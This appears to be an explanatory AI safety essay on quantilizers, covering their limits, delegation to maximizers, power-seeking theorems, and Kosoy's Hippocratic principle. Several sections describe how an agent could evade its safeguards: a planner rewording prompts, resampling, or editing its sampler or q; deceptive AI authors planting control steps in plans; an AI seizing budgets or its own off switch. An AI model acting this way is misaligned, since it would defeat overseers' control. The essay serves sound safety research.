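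A simple calculation suggests that 50% is too little for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Suppose each new model learns its training data perfectly, and the data combines the original human plans with plans from the latest quantilizer. The table shows how many times as likely as in the original human data the agent can make a plan:

| Agent's share of the training data | Before retraining | After one round | After two | After three |
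|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 55 | 280 | 1,405 |
| 5% | 10 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |

If the agent's share is larger than q, its own earlier plans can fill the whole top slice, and the factor keeps growing until only the best-scoring plan is left. If the share is smaller than q, the factor levels off, at 19 in the last row. So at least 90% of the data would have to come from people, even before allowing for errors in the model.

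Marks and a commenter disagree about how quickly bad behavior would spread. Marks imagines an agent that remembers 10,000 attempts at a task, aims for the top 5%, and happens to get an enormous score once by cheating. Only one of its 500 best attempts involves cheating, so a model that imitates those 500 should rarely cheat, and people would have time to intervene. The commenter replies that an agent with a good model of its environment can learn from a single example. One enormous score could change its idea of what a top score is, and its behavior would switch immediately.

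Marks answers that the agent imitates past attempts with a given score and doesn't search for whatever would produce that score. But cheating still wouldn't stay rare for long. If the model cheats one time in 500, the next 10,000 attempts will include about 20 cheats, all in the top 500. Each complete turnover of the memory multiplies the rate by 20, which is 1/q again, so it rises from 0.2% to 4% and then to 80%.

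A brain-like agent might avoid part of this problem if its world model keeps track of who did what. If the agent discovers a way to cheat, its prediction of what managers do should not change. But this separation doesn't help once managers copy the agent, or when they sign reports that an AI wrote.

Designers could freeze the human model before the agent starts work. But the world would gradually become less like the data the model learned from, leading to the problem that Cohen and colleagues found with imitators in new situations. Alternatively, designers could update the model using only records of people who work without AI, but those people may become hard to find and may not be typical of careful managers.

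## Can a quantilizer build a maximizer?

A quantilizer can build a maximizer, but at most 1/q times as often as the people it models would. Factory managers choosing an electricity contract would almost never build one, but AI researchers might every week, because building systems that maximize a score is part of their job. A further problem for a brain-like agent is that its sampler sits inside a planner that learns from reward and may learn ways around the sampler.

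### Why delegation scores well

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection against satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* in 2011, before quantilization was proposed. Suppose a satisficer's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its target is an expected utility of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, but it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer.

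Armstrong argues that, for any utility function U, an agent that maximizes U achieves at least as much expected U as an otherwise identical agent that satisfices, because the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. The exception is a world where others punish agents for being maximizers. If the satisficer's own plan would be complicated and converting itself into a maximizer is simple, converting is the easier way to reach its target.

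A comment on the post describes a case where a satisficer can meet its target only by converting itself into a maximizer. The satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. The satisficer would accept the 9 and so average only 8.5, while a maximizer would hold out for the 10 and average 9. Other commenters point out that a satisficer unable to change its own code could build a maximizing helper instead, which might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target.

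*Mild optimization*, a reference article on LessWrong, describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer would approve of a successor that satisfices, but it would also approve of one that maximizes.

The inequality also applies to a quantilizer's ranking. If one of the 200 drafts in the factory example proposes giving the whole job to a capable AI that minimizes costs, a competent thought assessor should rank that draft near the top. The new AI would pursue the same proxy utility with no base distribution to restrain it, so flaws in the proxy would matter as much as they do for any other maximizer.

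### How rare it has to be

MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize, because a plan that is "bizarre" under the base distribution makes up very little of the slice a quantilizer samples from.

Let p be the probability that a person in the agent's position would launch a maximizer. The quantilizer then does so with probability at most p/q:

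| q | Limit if p is one in a million | Limit if p is one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | No protection |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | No protection |
| 0.000001 | No protection | No protection |

When q is no larger than p, plans that launch a maximizer can fill the entire slice. The agent reaches these limits whenever such plans rank above all others. Armstrong's inequality gives a reason to expect that ranking, so designers should treat the limits as estimates rather than remote worst cases.

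The limits also apply to each decision separately. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of launching a maximizer on each task has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand tasks, and one launch may be enough if the maximizer is sufficiently capable.

Taylor's proof still holds. The hidden cost of an action includes everything that follows from it, including whatever a new maximizer does years later, so the cost bound already covers delegation. But the bound's value depends on p. Suppose a launch would do a trillion dollars of harm. If p is one in a million, the chance of a launch adds $1 million to the expected cost of a single human decision, and at q = 0.001 it could add $1 billion to that of the agent's decision.

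### Would people do it?

People often train AI systems to get the highest possible score, so a good model of human behavior would not give this a low probability. Suppose the designers ask for what an AI researcher would do about the factory's costs. If half of all researchers would train an agent to minimize those costs, then even q = 0.5 gives no protection.

Most of these systems would be harmless. A program that searches for the cheapest delivery schedule is a maximizer, but it can only produce schedules. The danger comes from a maximizer that is capable and general. People rarely launch one, partly because they don't want to and partly because they can't, but the agent may be able to.

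For example, one manager in a hundred might write "get an AI to run the factory and cut costs however it can". The plan does nothing if the manager has no such AI, but an agent that knows how to build one could turn it into a real launch. To estimate p, designers would therefore have to count every plan that the agent could turn into a launch, including plans that would fail if a human tried them. They would also have to keep revising the estimate, because p rises as powerful AI becomes easier to obtain, even if managers' attitudes stay the same.

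Wanting an easy life doesn't keep people from delegating either. *Mild optimization* points out that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence might eventually get lazy and build an AGI, since that takes only limited effort. Building a second AGI would be mild in the article's sense only if the second one also optimizes mildly.

A base distribution limited to narrow tasks is much safer. If the agent can only choose the factory's heating temperature for each hour of the day, none of its actions can build a maximizer, so p is zero and the agent's probability of building one is zero at any q. But this safety comes from restricting the possible actions, and a maximizer with the same restriction couldn't build another maximizer either. Quantilization matters more for broad tasks, such as writing a plan in ordinary English, where p is harder to estimate.

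A human base distribution may not rule out self-modification. People cannot rewrite the rule by which their brains make decisions, but programmers routinely edit code, and the agent's decision rule would be code on a computer. A model of programmers could therefore represent changing that rule as ordinary programming work.

Before the agent ranks the drafts, designers could also filter out those that build an AI or give one control. If the filter catches nine in ten of these drafts, p and the limit both fall by a factor of ten. Defining what the filter should catch is hard, because there are many ways to add optimization to the world without building a complete new agent. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a thermostat, which forces part of the environment to a particular temperature.

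### Why successors might not quantilize

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that quantilization probably doesn't "tile". A decision rule tiles if agents that use it tend to pass it on to their successors. A quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself, or to make any new agent it builds a quantilizer.

*Mild optimization* is more favorable to quantilizers. It treats them as progress because they are less ready than satisficers to become maximizers. The two views are compatible. The base distribution can make it rare for the agent to build any successor, but when it does, the ranking doesn't favor successors that quantilize.

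Suppose 1% of human plans give the job to a new maximizer, another 1% give it to a new quantilizer, and both score better than all other plans. With q = 0.1, the agent builds each of them 10% of the time, but with q = 0.01 it always builds the maximizer, because the maximizer scores higher. The example also overstates the share of plans that use a quantilizer, since very few people who build AI systems make them quantilize.

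Agents often have a reason to preserve their goals, but that reason doesn't protect quantilization. *Embedded Agency* describes a type of agent, due to Daniel Dewey, that judges every plan by its current utility function. The agent rejects plans to tamper with that function because they look bad according to the function itself. But if a brain-like quantilizer used its current thought assessors to judge a plan to lower its own q, the plan would look good, because a lower q leads to higher scores.

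*Infrafunctions and robust optimization* starts from the same difficulty. With an ordinary utility function, choosing at random is optimal only when several options tie for best. Ties are rare, so an agent comes under pressure to stop randomizing as it gets smarter. The essay proposes a type of goal that removes this pressure.

As in the earlier game against an adversary, an agent that aims to do well under the worst utility function in some set has a reason to keep randomizing, and presumably to build successors that also randomize. But in Byrnes's account, a brain-like agent gives each thought a single final value, so it would lack this reason. To give it one, the designers would have to change how it values plans as well as how it selects them.

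### What the power-seeking theorems imply

A maximizer is useful for almost any goal, and so is control over resources. Some theorists have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek such control. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends these proofs to agents that don't maximize, including some quantilizers.

Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player has three possible outcomes: being killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer dies in two of the six cases and eats fruit in the other four. It has to stay alive to eat either fruit, so most of the possible goals favor survival. In general, an agent with more power can reach more outcomes, so more goals favor having power.

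The proof depends on the agent being retargetable, meaning that swapping the utilities of different outcomes can change which kind of outcome it chooses. Suppose that for every goal that makes the agent choose death, there are n different rearrangements of that goal that make it choose survival, with none counted twice. Then at least n times as many goals make it choose survival as make it choose death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

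Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over the available options. With three outcomes, one of them death, and q = 1/3, this quantilizer is just a maximizer. With q = 2/3, it picks one of the two best outcomes at random. It then always survives under the two rankings that put death last and has an even chance under the other four, so no ranking makes it more likely to die than to survive.

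A base distribution taken from people is not uniform, and this can change the result. Suppose an agent can ask the factory's owners for permission to spend money or seize control of either of two budgets. People ask 98% of the time and seize each budget 1% of the time. With q = 0.5, the agent seizes a budget at most 4% of the time, however the designers assign the utilities. Swapping the utilities can't make seizing a budget more likely than asking, so in this respect the agent isn't retargetable. With q = 0.01, the agent always takes the highest-scoring option, which is seizing a budget in four of the six possible assignments.

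The random draw alone therefore doesn't prevent power-seeking. The protection comes from a base distribution in which seizing power is rare and a q that is large compared with the probability of seizing power. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a broader theorem about every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The theorem doesn't cover a quantilizer based on human behavior, because that quantilizer also uses the probability that a human would choose each option.

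The theorems count possible goals but don't estimate which ones designers would choose. Turner and Tadepalli note that they haven't proved that people will build unaligned agents that seek power. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what this family of theorems implies about existential risk from AI.

### Samples that aren't people

The agent might also get a maximizer's plan without building a maximizer. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a quantilizer that draws many samples from a model trained on human writing and returns the best. With few samples, it might produce the work of a biologist who could plausibly be alive today. With more, it might produce that biologist's work on the best day of their life, or the work of a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist. Worse, it might produce the work of a deceptive AI pretending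 to be a capable, well-meaning biologist. Jermyn doesn't know how to avoid this.

Selecting for quality makes the chosen plan more likely to come from an AI. Suppose that in the agent's model, one plan in 10,000 comes from an AI, and half of the AI-written plans are brilliant, compared with one in 10,000 of the human ones. Then a third of the brilliant plans come from an AI, so an agent with a q low enough to keep only brilliant plans would submit an AI's plan one time in three. With q = 0.01, it would do so at most one time in a hundred.

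If an AI author were deceptive, it would write whatever plan it expected to rank highly. The plan could look like a sensible way to save money and still contain a step that gives the AI control later. A filter meant to reject plans that launch an AI might well miss it.

A brain-like agent has an advantage here over a model trained only on text. Its world model represents people and machines as well as documents, so designers could ask it to predict what a person they can see typing will write. But this conflicts with the earlier suggestion to imagine a manager writing on behalf of an AI system, which was meant to keep the drafts truthful when the agent submits them. The more the imagined scene involves an AI, the more likely the world model is to predict what an AI would write. Asking for an unusually capable manager could have the same effect.

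### The planner around the sampler

So far, the sampler has worked as its designers intended, but in a brain-like agent it would be one component of a system that learns to get reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes classifies brain-like AGI as a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. An actor proposes what to do, a critic judges how good it is, and both use a learned model of the world. He thinks the safety problems of brain-like AGI are closer to those of MuZero than to those of a language model. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games by planning with its own learned model.

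Such a planner could defeat the sampler without intending to. Suppose it words the request for drafts itself and happens to ask what a manager would do "under extreme pressure to cut costs". If the resulting plans score better, reinforcement learning makes that wording more common. The quantilizer still works as specified, but it now samples plans from desperate managers, who may be much more willing to hand the factory to an AI.

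The planner could also learn to run the sampler many times on the same task and keep the best result. With 1,000 draws, a one in a thousand chance of getting a plan to launch a maximizer can again rise to 63%. Each draw satisfies the bound, but the bound doesn't cover the planner's second round of selection.

A slower route is through the agent's experience. The world model learns from what the agent observes, which the planner influences. If the agent spends most of its time watching ruthless cost-cutters because they provide useful ideas, the model may come to predict that ordinary managers behave like them. If the agent can write to the computer it runs on, the most direct route is to change the sampler, by lowering q or skipping the random draw.

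*Embedded Agency* describes a similar conflict in a simple imaginary agent. One part tries to form accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the first. Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the parts as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic, but they still recommend designs that don't rely on the parts being equally powerful. A quantilizing brain-like agent would not be such a design if it were safe only while the planner was too weak to influence the sampler.

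To pass, a design would have to keep several things out of the planner's reach:

- The human model should learn only from the accuracy of its predictions, never from reward, and the planner shouldn't choose its training data.
- People or fixed code should write the request for drafts and decide how many times the sampler runs.
- The random draw, the value of q and the code that applies them should be somewhere the agent can't change.
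- The agent should carry out the selected plan as written, without the planner filling in important details.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. A plan such as "renegotiate the electricity contract" leaves hundreds of smaller decisions open, and if the planner makes them by looking for the highest score, the agent is a maximizer in everything except its choice of plan. *Mild optimization* warns that at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. A brain-like agent normally thinks in such steps, since it keeps the thoughts that score well and drops the others.

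The first requirement undermines part of the proposal's original appeal, which was that designers would get a human model without extra work. The planner constantly uses and influences the agent's own model, so designers would have to make a separate copy, protect it and keep it up to date.

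## How safe is an agent that is only as safe as the people it models?

Even with a perfect model of people, a quantilizer is only guaranteed to keep its expected harm within 1/q times the expected harm people would do. That limit is reassuring for tasks in which people rarely do harm that the score misses. It is much less reassuring if ordinary actions can have huge hidden benefits as well as huge hidden harms, if the model describes people in situations nobody has observed, or if millions of copies of the agent are working at once.

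### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Taylor's proof assumes that actions can have hidden costs but not hidden benefits. Carey works out what happens when that assumption changes. Let I(a) be everything about action a that the proxy utility U(a) leaves out, with benefits positive and harms negative, so the action's true utility is U(a) + I(a). The only requirement Carey keeps is that I averages at least −k over people's actions. The designers want the rule with the best worst case, and which rule that is depends on how large the hidden effects can be. As before, P is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's distribution.

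| Possible hidden effects | Best rule | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, no benefit | Quantilizing | Average U under Q − k/q |
| Unlimited harm, benefit up to c | Quantilizing | Average U under Q − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Harm up to c, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − c, or average U under P − k |
| Unlimited harm and benefit | Imitating | Average U under P − k |

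Even modest hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely actions, proxy utilities ran from 200 to 200,000 and people's average hidden cost was 1,000. Quantilizing with q = 0.1 guaranteed 180,100, and imitation guaranteed 99,100. Suppose an action can also have a hidden benefit of up to 9,000. For example, 999 of the actions might each have the full benefit while the other does almost 10 million units of harm. People's average hidden cost would still be 1,000, because the benefits offset most of the harm. But a quantilizer that keeps the bad action and only 99 of the good ones loses most of that offset, and its guarantee falls to 99,100, the same as imitation's. Raising q to about 0.32 increases the guarantee to about 146,000. If the possible benefit is 99,000 or more, no quantilizer can guarantee more than imitation.

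When harm has a limit and benefits don't, an adversary can put the maximum harm on every action the quantilizer keeps and balance it with a huge benefit on an action it discards. With a limit of 50,000, the quantilizer guarantees 140,100 and a maximizer guarantees 150,000. With a limit of 150,000, the maximizer guarantees only 50,000, and imitation is best. Carey proves that any other rule's worst case is no better than a weighted average of the guarantees from maximizing and imitation, so it can't beat the higher of the two. This result depends on the possible hidden benefits, without which the quantilizer would guarantee 180,100 at the limit of 50,000.

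If both harm and benefit are unlimited, an agent that departs from imitation at all loses the guarantee. Suppose people take each of two actions 10% of the time, and one does $10 billion of hidden good while the other does $10 billion of hidden harm. The two effects cancel on average when people act. An agent that takes the good action 9% of the time and the harmful one 11% of the time loses $200 million on average, and this loss has no limit because the hidden effects have none.

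Carey thinks it is unrealistic to assume a limit on harm, because the actions of people and AIs can have astronomical effects. For a fully general, autonomous agent, Carey favors the last row of the table, where only imitation is safe in theory. Brain emulation and similar projects might then still be safe, but Carey expects them to produce faster thinkers rather than better ones. Quantilization might be useful for a task that meets four conditions:

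1. It is enough to do the task better than the human demonstrator by some small factor, 1/q.
2. People convey everything important through either the utility function or their own behavior.
3. The agent doesn't make enormous, unseen benefits less frequent.
4. The proxy utility rises steeply enough among people's better actions to make it worth departing from imitation.

The packaging factory could well meet the first and last conditions, since some managers' plans probably save far more than others. The third is harder to check. A manager who walks around the factory every morning may notice a gas leak once every several years, though nobody would list this as a reason for the walk. If plans that replace the walk with desk work save slightly more money, the agent will tend to choose them. Carey considers it an open question whether any realistic, important task meets all four conditions.

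### Butterfly effects

Taylor raised an extreme version of this problem in 2015. Small actions can have large consequences through long chains of events, as when a late delivery changes who meets whom. Most ordinary actions might therefore be very good or very bad, and a superintelligent agent could perhaps predict which. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in such cases.

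Suppose half of a manager's ordinary choices eventually do $1 billion of good each and the other half do $1 billion of harm each. The average effect is zero, but the cost bound counts only the harm, which averages $500 million per choice. At q = 0.05 the bound allows 20 times that, or $10 billion. None of these choices could do that much harm, so the bound holds but rules nothing out.

Whether the agent does harm depends on how it ranks plans. If a plan's savings are unrelated to its distant effects, good and bad effects will be equally common among the top plans and will still cancel on average. The danger is greater if the agent can predict distant effects and its score depends on some of them. If 51% of the top plans have harmful effects instead of 50%, the expected loss is $20 million, or 20 times what the factory's owners hoped to save. Designers could reduce this risk by scoring only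 near-term results, such as next year's costs, so that the ranking contains less information about the distant future. This suggestion is an inference, and following it wouldn't restore the guarantee.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. This assumption allows hidden benefits as well as harms. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They prove that an agent can improve on the base policy's true reward if it optimizes the proxy with a penalty for departing from that policy. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty.

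They don't apply this to quantilizers, but a short calculation from the same assumption does. Measure gains in standard deviations of people's scores, and let r be the correlation. A quantilizer's gain in true utility over imitation is then at least

(gain in proxy utility − √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1))) / r

If people's proxy scores follow a bell curve, this guarantees an improvement at q = 0.5 only when the correlation r is above about 0.60. The threshold rises to 0.81 at q = 0.1 and 0.96 at q = 0.01. The assumption doesn't solve the problem of butterfly effects, though. If plans differ by a few million dollars in savings but a billion in distant effects, the correlation between savings and true value will be close to zero.

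### Which people, and in what situation?

The guarantee also depends on whom the designers ask the model to imitate. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines prompting a language model to describe how a good person would do a task. The model might instead imitate someone who isn't very good but believes they are, and that person fits the prompt too. Asking for someone "good and extremely capable" gets better work but raises the odds of a bad outcome. A brilliant biologist might invent something very useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn notes that making people more capable has this drawback with or without AI.

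Asking for an unusual person is a form of selection. If a fraction p of managers fit a description, modeling only those managers can make a plan up to 1/p times as likely as it is among managers in general, the same limit as quantilizing with q = p. If the designers ask for a one-in-a-thousand manager and then keep the best 5% of that manager's plans, a plan can become up to 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 times as likely.

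Carey made a similar point about language models such as GPT-3. They generate human-like text, so a prompted model resembles a quantilizer, but its q is as small as the probability that a person would have written the prompt. Any guarantee relative to human writing in general is therefore very weak. This measure of risk is pessimistic, since a prompt may be improbable only because it includes a factory's name and last year's energy bills. But a worst-case bound is equally weak whether such details or a phrase like "at any cost" make the prompt that improbable.

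Relative to exceptional managers, the factor is still only 20. The designers could rely on that factor if they knew how often exceptional managers cause disasters, but there are few such people to observe. If a thousand of them each made one relevant decision a week, it would take 58 years to collect the three million disaster-free decisions needed to show a disaster rate below one in a million.

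For some requests, there are no people to observe. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes a possible period in which AI systems can imitate people well but can't easily go far beyond them. Developers could still get some superhuman performance by speeding up the simulated person, reducing the noise in their behavior, or simulating them on a good day. The designers of a brain-like quantilizer would have the same options, and they would also be tempted to give the simulated person the same copies and access that the agent has.

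A manager running at 100 times normal speed would experience an eight-hour day as 800 hours, or more than a month without a break. Waiting a day for a supplier's reply would feel like waiting over three months. This manager might also be able to read every employee's email and work alongside 10,000 copies of themselves. The errors that Cohen and colleagues found in unfamiliar situations would make this manager's behavior hard to predict, but even a perfect prediction might not be reassuring. Ordinary managers have colleagues who can object, bosses who can fire them and limited time to do damage, and some of their good behavior surely depends on these constraints.

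The safer choice is to model a typical manager working at normal speed with normal access, and to give the agent no more power than that manager has, but this removes much of the reason for using an AI.

### Many copies, small risks

A limit on the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk, because an AI system can make far more decisions than a person can. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that companies like OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "human-equivalent digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do. The estimate is speculative, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

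Suppose each copy makes ten important decisions a day, and people in its position would cause a disaster in one such decision in a trillion. At q = 0.01, the limit for the agent is one in ten billion:

| Number of copies | Average time between disasters if people decide | Shortest average time the bound allows for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 680 years | 6.8 years |
| 7 million | 39 years | 143 days |
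| 300 million | 11 months | 3.3 days |

To keep the total risk constant, the designers would have to raise q in proportion to the number of decisions. With 7 million copies, they would need a q of about 0.26 to hold the expected number of disasters to one per decade, so the agent could discard only the worst three-quarters of what people do.

The table assumes that a single decision causes each disaster, but copies of an agent can also do harm together. Suppose one manager in ten would move production to midnight, when electricity is cheap. If people run 10,000 factories, about 1,000 will move, and the power grid can cope. If copies of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 run the factories instead, and this plan scores best, all 10,000 will move and may cause a blackout. Each copy is only ten times as likely as a person to choose the plan, but the harm to the grid could be far more than ten times as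 great. The same problem arises when one agent draws separately at each of the many steps in a long task.

Tests can give some warning of rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many requests was to produce a given bad behavior, such as a power-seeking action. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. This let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Tests on a million decisions could therefore support forecasts for a billion, but in the example above, 7 million copies would make more than a billion decisions in about two weeks. Testers also have to know which behavior to look for, whereas the cost bound covers harms nobody has thought of.

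### Doing no worse than the user

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not be expected, given the user's own beliefs, to make things worse than if the user carried on alone. A user choosing between running such an AI and continuing to think about other designs would then expect to lose nothing by running it.

Kosoy also outlined a way to meet this standard. The AI and the user share one set of controls, such as a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. Because both can take the same actions, the AI doesn't have to translate human movements into its own. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail over different periods, such as the next hour or month, if they continue without help. The AI learns what the user tends to do and how different actions change these reports.

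An AI that maximized the user's reported chance of success might manipulate the user or hack the channel that carries the reports. Kosoy calls this corruption and counts it as failing the task. To limit it, the AI quantilizes over short periods, using the user's own policy as the base distribution and ranking outcomes by the chance of success the user reports at the end of each period. If the user acting alone would end up corrupted with probability e, and the AI keeps the best fraction f, its probability of corruption is at most e/f, which is Taylor's bound. Kosoy's earlier paper, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, shows how to extend quantilization beyond a single choice.

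Byrnes explains the proposal with an example in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. Suppose the user correctly puts the chance of disaster in the next hour at no more than 1%. The AI draws five samples of what the user might do in that hour and carries out the best one, so its chance of disaster is at most 5%. It takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. If the user has a 30% chance of eventual success alone, and the AI's plan would raise this to 40% when nothing goes wrong, the overall chance of success is at least 38% and the AI should act. If the plan would raise it only to 31%, the overall chance could be as low as about 29%, and the AI should leave the user in control. The AI can therefore work out how much selection is justified, whereas in Taylor's version somebody has to choose q.

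The periods have to be short because people mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail. Suppose a user working alone would succeed one time in a thousand, but would be corrupted into falsely reporting success one time in a hundred. Ten of every eleven reported successes would be false, so an AI that selected whole attempts by their final report would mostly select corrupted ones. A user who expects to fail eventually may still be confident of not failing within a single hour, so an improved report at the end of that hour is probably genuine. The AI can then repeat this for the next hour.

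The AI's safety still depends on the user. If the real risk in the example were 10% an hour instead of 1%, five draws could raise it to 41%. Even with a well-calibrated user, an AI with a 5% hourly risk could have a 34% chance of disaster over an eight-hour day, compared with 8% for the user at 1% an hour. The AI would accept this risk only if the expected gains were large enough, but weighing the two is safe only if the user's estimates also reflect how much worse some failures are than others.

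One complaint about the proposal is that an AI sampling from the user's policy can only do what the user might do. Kosoy agrees, and accepts this limit in exchange for safety. Giving every action some probability wouldn't remove the limit, because some sequences of actions would still be too unlikely for the AI ever to choose. But Kosoy uses quantilization only to show that the standard is achievable. The AI's actual specification is to maximize the user's expected utility without breaking the Hippocratic principle, and there may be better ways to do that, for instance by assuming that the user is roughly rational. Even the quantilizing version could play chess much better than its user, though not as well as an AI that aims only to win. It would do this by repeatedly finding short sequences of moves that lead to positions the user recognizes as good but would need luck to reach.

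Byrnes has a more basic objection, which also applies to a brain-like quantilizer. To predict an action's consequences better than the user can, the AI needs an excellent world model, including concepts the user hasn't thought of yet. If the user is about to type a new idea about AI safety, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes doubts that a system can learn this well just by adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses. He thinks it would have to try out lines of thought, set itself subgoals and learn from reward which thoughts are productive, as people do. A system that learns this way might decide to take control of its own off switch so that it could keep improving its understanding. It could become dangerous while still learning to predict people, before the quantilizer had made any draws. Kosoy agrees that an AI needs to learn in this way, and is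 trying to describe such learning mathematically, but doesn't think this need invalidates the approach.

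## How much does quantilization add to imitation, and is it practical?

Quantilization adds a small amount of selection to imitation, and the drawbacks of adding more grow quickly. Designers could build a rough quantilizer from a language model today. A brain-like agent would probably lose far more ability than a language model if it had to choose among human actions, because the agent's ability wouldn't come from imitation.

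### What a thousand samples add

One bit of selection is the effect of discarding the worse half of the options. Keeping the top fraction q takes log2(1/q) such halvings, so q = 0.001 adds about 10 bits. The simplest way to find an action in the top thousandth is to keep drawing from the base distribution until one turns up, which takes about 1,000 draws on average. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the returns diminish fast:

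| q | Bits of selection | Average number of draws | Average score, in standard deviations above the human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 3.37 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.95 |

Suppose managers' plans for the packaging factory save $500,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $300,000. With ten draws, the owners get a plan that saves about $1.03 million. With a thousand they get $1.51 million, and with a million they get $1.98 million. Going from a thousand draws to a million takes 999,000 extra draws and makes the limit on harm a thousand times weaker.

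Jermyn concludes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that this gain is too small to justify the resources it takes, and developers would probably get more from training a bigger model for longer. Jermyn also sees no real safety advantage over the underlying model, since a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful.

A commenter replies that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that don't imitate anyone. They are meant to be safer than those systems when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. This comparison suits a brain-like agent well, because the alternative is a planner that looks for the highest score. The commenter also suggests that designers could avoid repeated sampling by drawing and filtering the samples once, then training a student model on the ones they keep. The student would produce top-slice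 actions directly, though any errors in its training would weaken the guarantee.

### A maximizer with a short output

Another critic argues that a quantilizer is effectively a maximizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. Suppose a program prints a numbered list of random plans from the base distribution. A plan from the top thousandth will usually appear within the first few thousand entries, and its number takes about 10 to 12 bits to write. A maximizer that could output only that number would score at least as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

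The argument also works in reverse, under an extra assumption. A maximizer limited to n bits has about 2^n possible messages. If the base distribution gives the best of them a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), where c is a constant, a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) will choose that message or something at least as good. The two kinds of agent are then equally capable, to within a fixed number of bits. The critic therefore considers quantilization a failure, since MIRI's researchers had already looked at restricting an AI's outputs and weren't satisfied with that approach.

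But the equivalence is about scores, and two agents with equal scores can do very different amounts of harm. If the ten bits pick from a list of human plans, no plan becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as it is among people, but there is no such limit if the bits can encode anything, such as a short command that switches off the factory's alarms. The reverse argument also needs a base distribution that gives every short message a reasonable probability, and managers would almost never type most short commands. So ten bits is a fair measure of how much selection quantilization adds, but the safety of quantilization depends on what those bits select from.

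### Early experiments

The first experiments used small games. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues tested the agent from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* on a grid of 25 squares. One, two or four goal squares gave a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square appeared to give 1 but was really worth nothing. Empty squares gave 0.1. The agent drew at random from the squares whose observed reward passed a threshold. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, the average true rewards were:

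| Goal squares | Q-learning (mostly takes the best-looking action) | Soft-max | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Choosing at random, with equal probability, among the goal squares and the corrupt square would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three rows. The quantilizer came close to these averages with two or four goals, but with one goal it did so only at the lowest threshold. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that settles on one square tends to get either almost everything or almost nothing.

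In 2019, Carey used human demonstrations in three games, each with a deliberately flawed score:

- In Mountain Car, the agent has to drive out of a valley to a finish line, but its score rewards being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 human attempts.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but its score rewards leaning forward. There were 3,835 human attempts.
- In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, but the designers don't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The data came from 380 human games.

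Carey built each quantilizer by training a network to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations. Carey reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in every game: it stayed on the right-hand hill in one, leaned forward until the robot fell over in another, and trapped the ball in the third. The quantilizers got better true results in all three.

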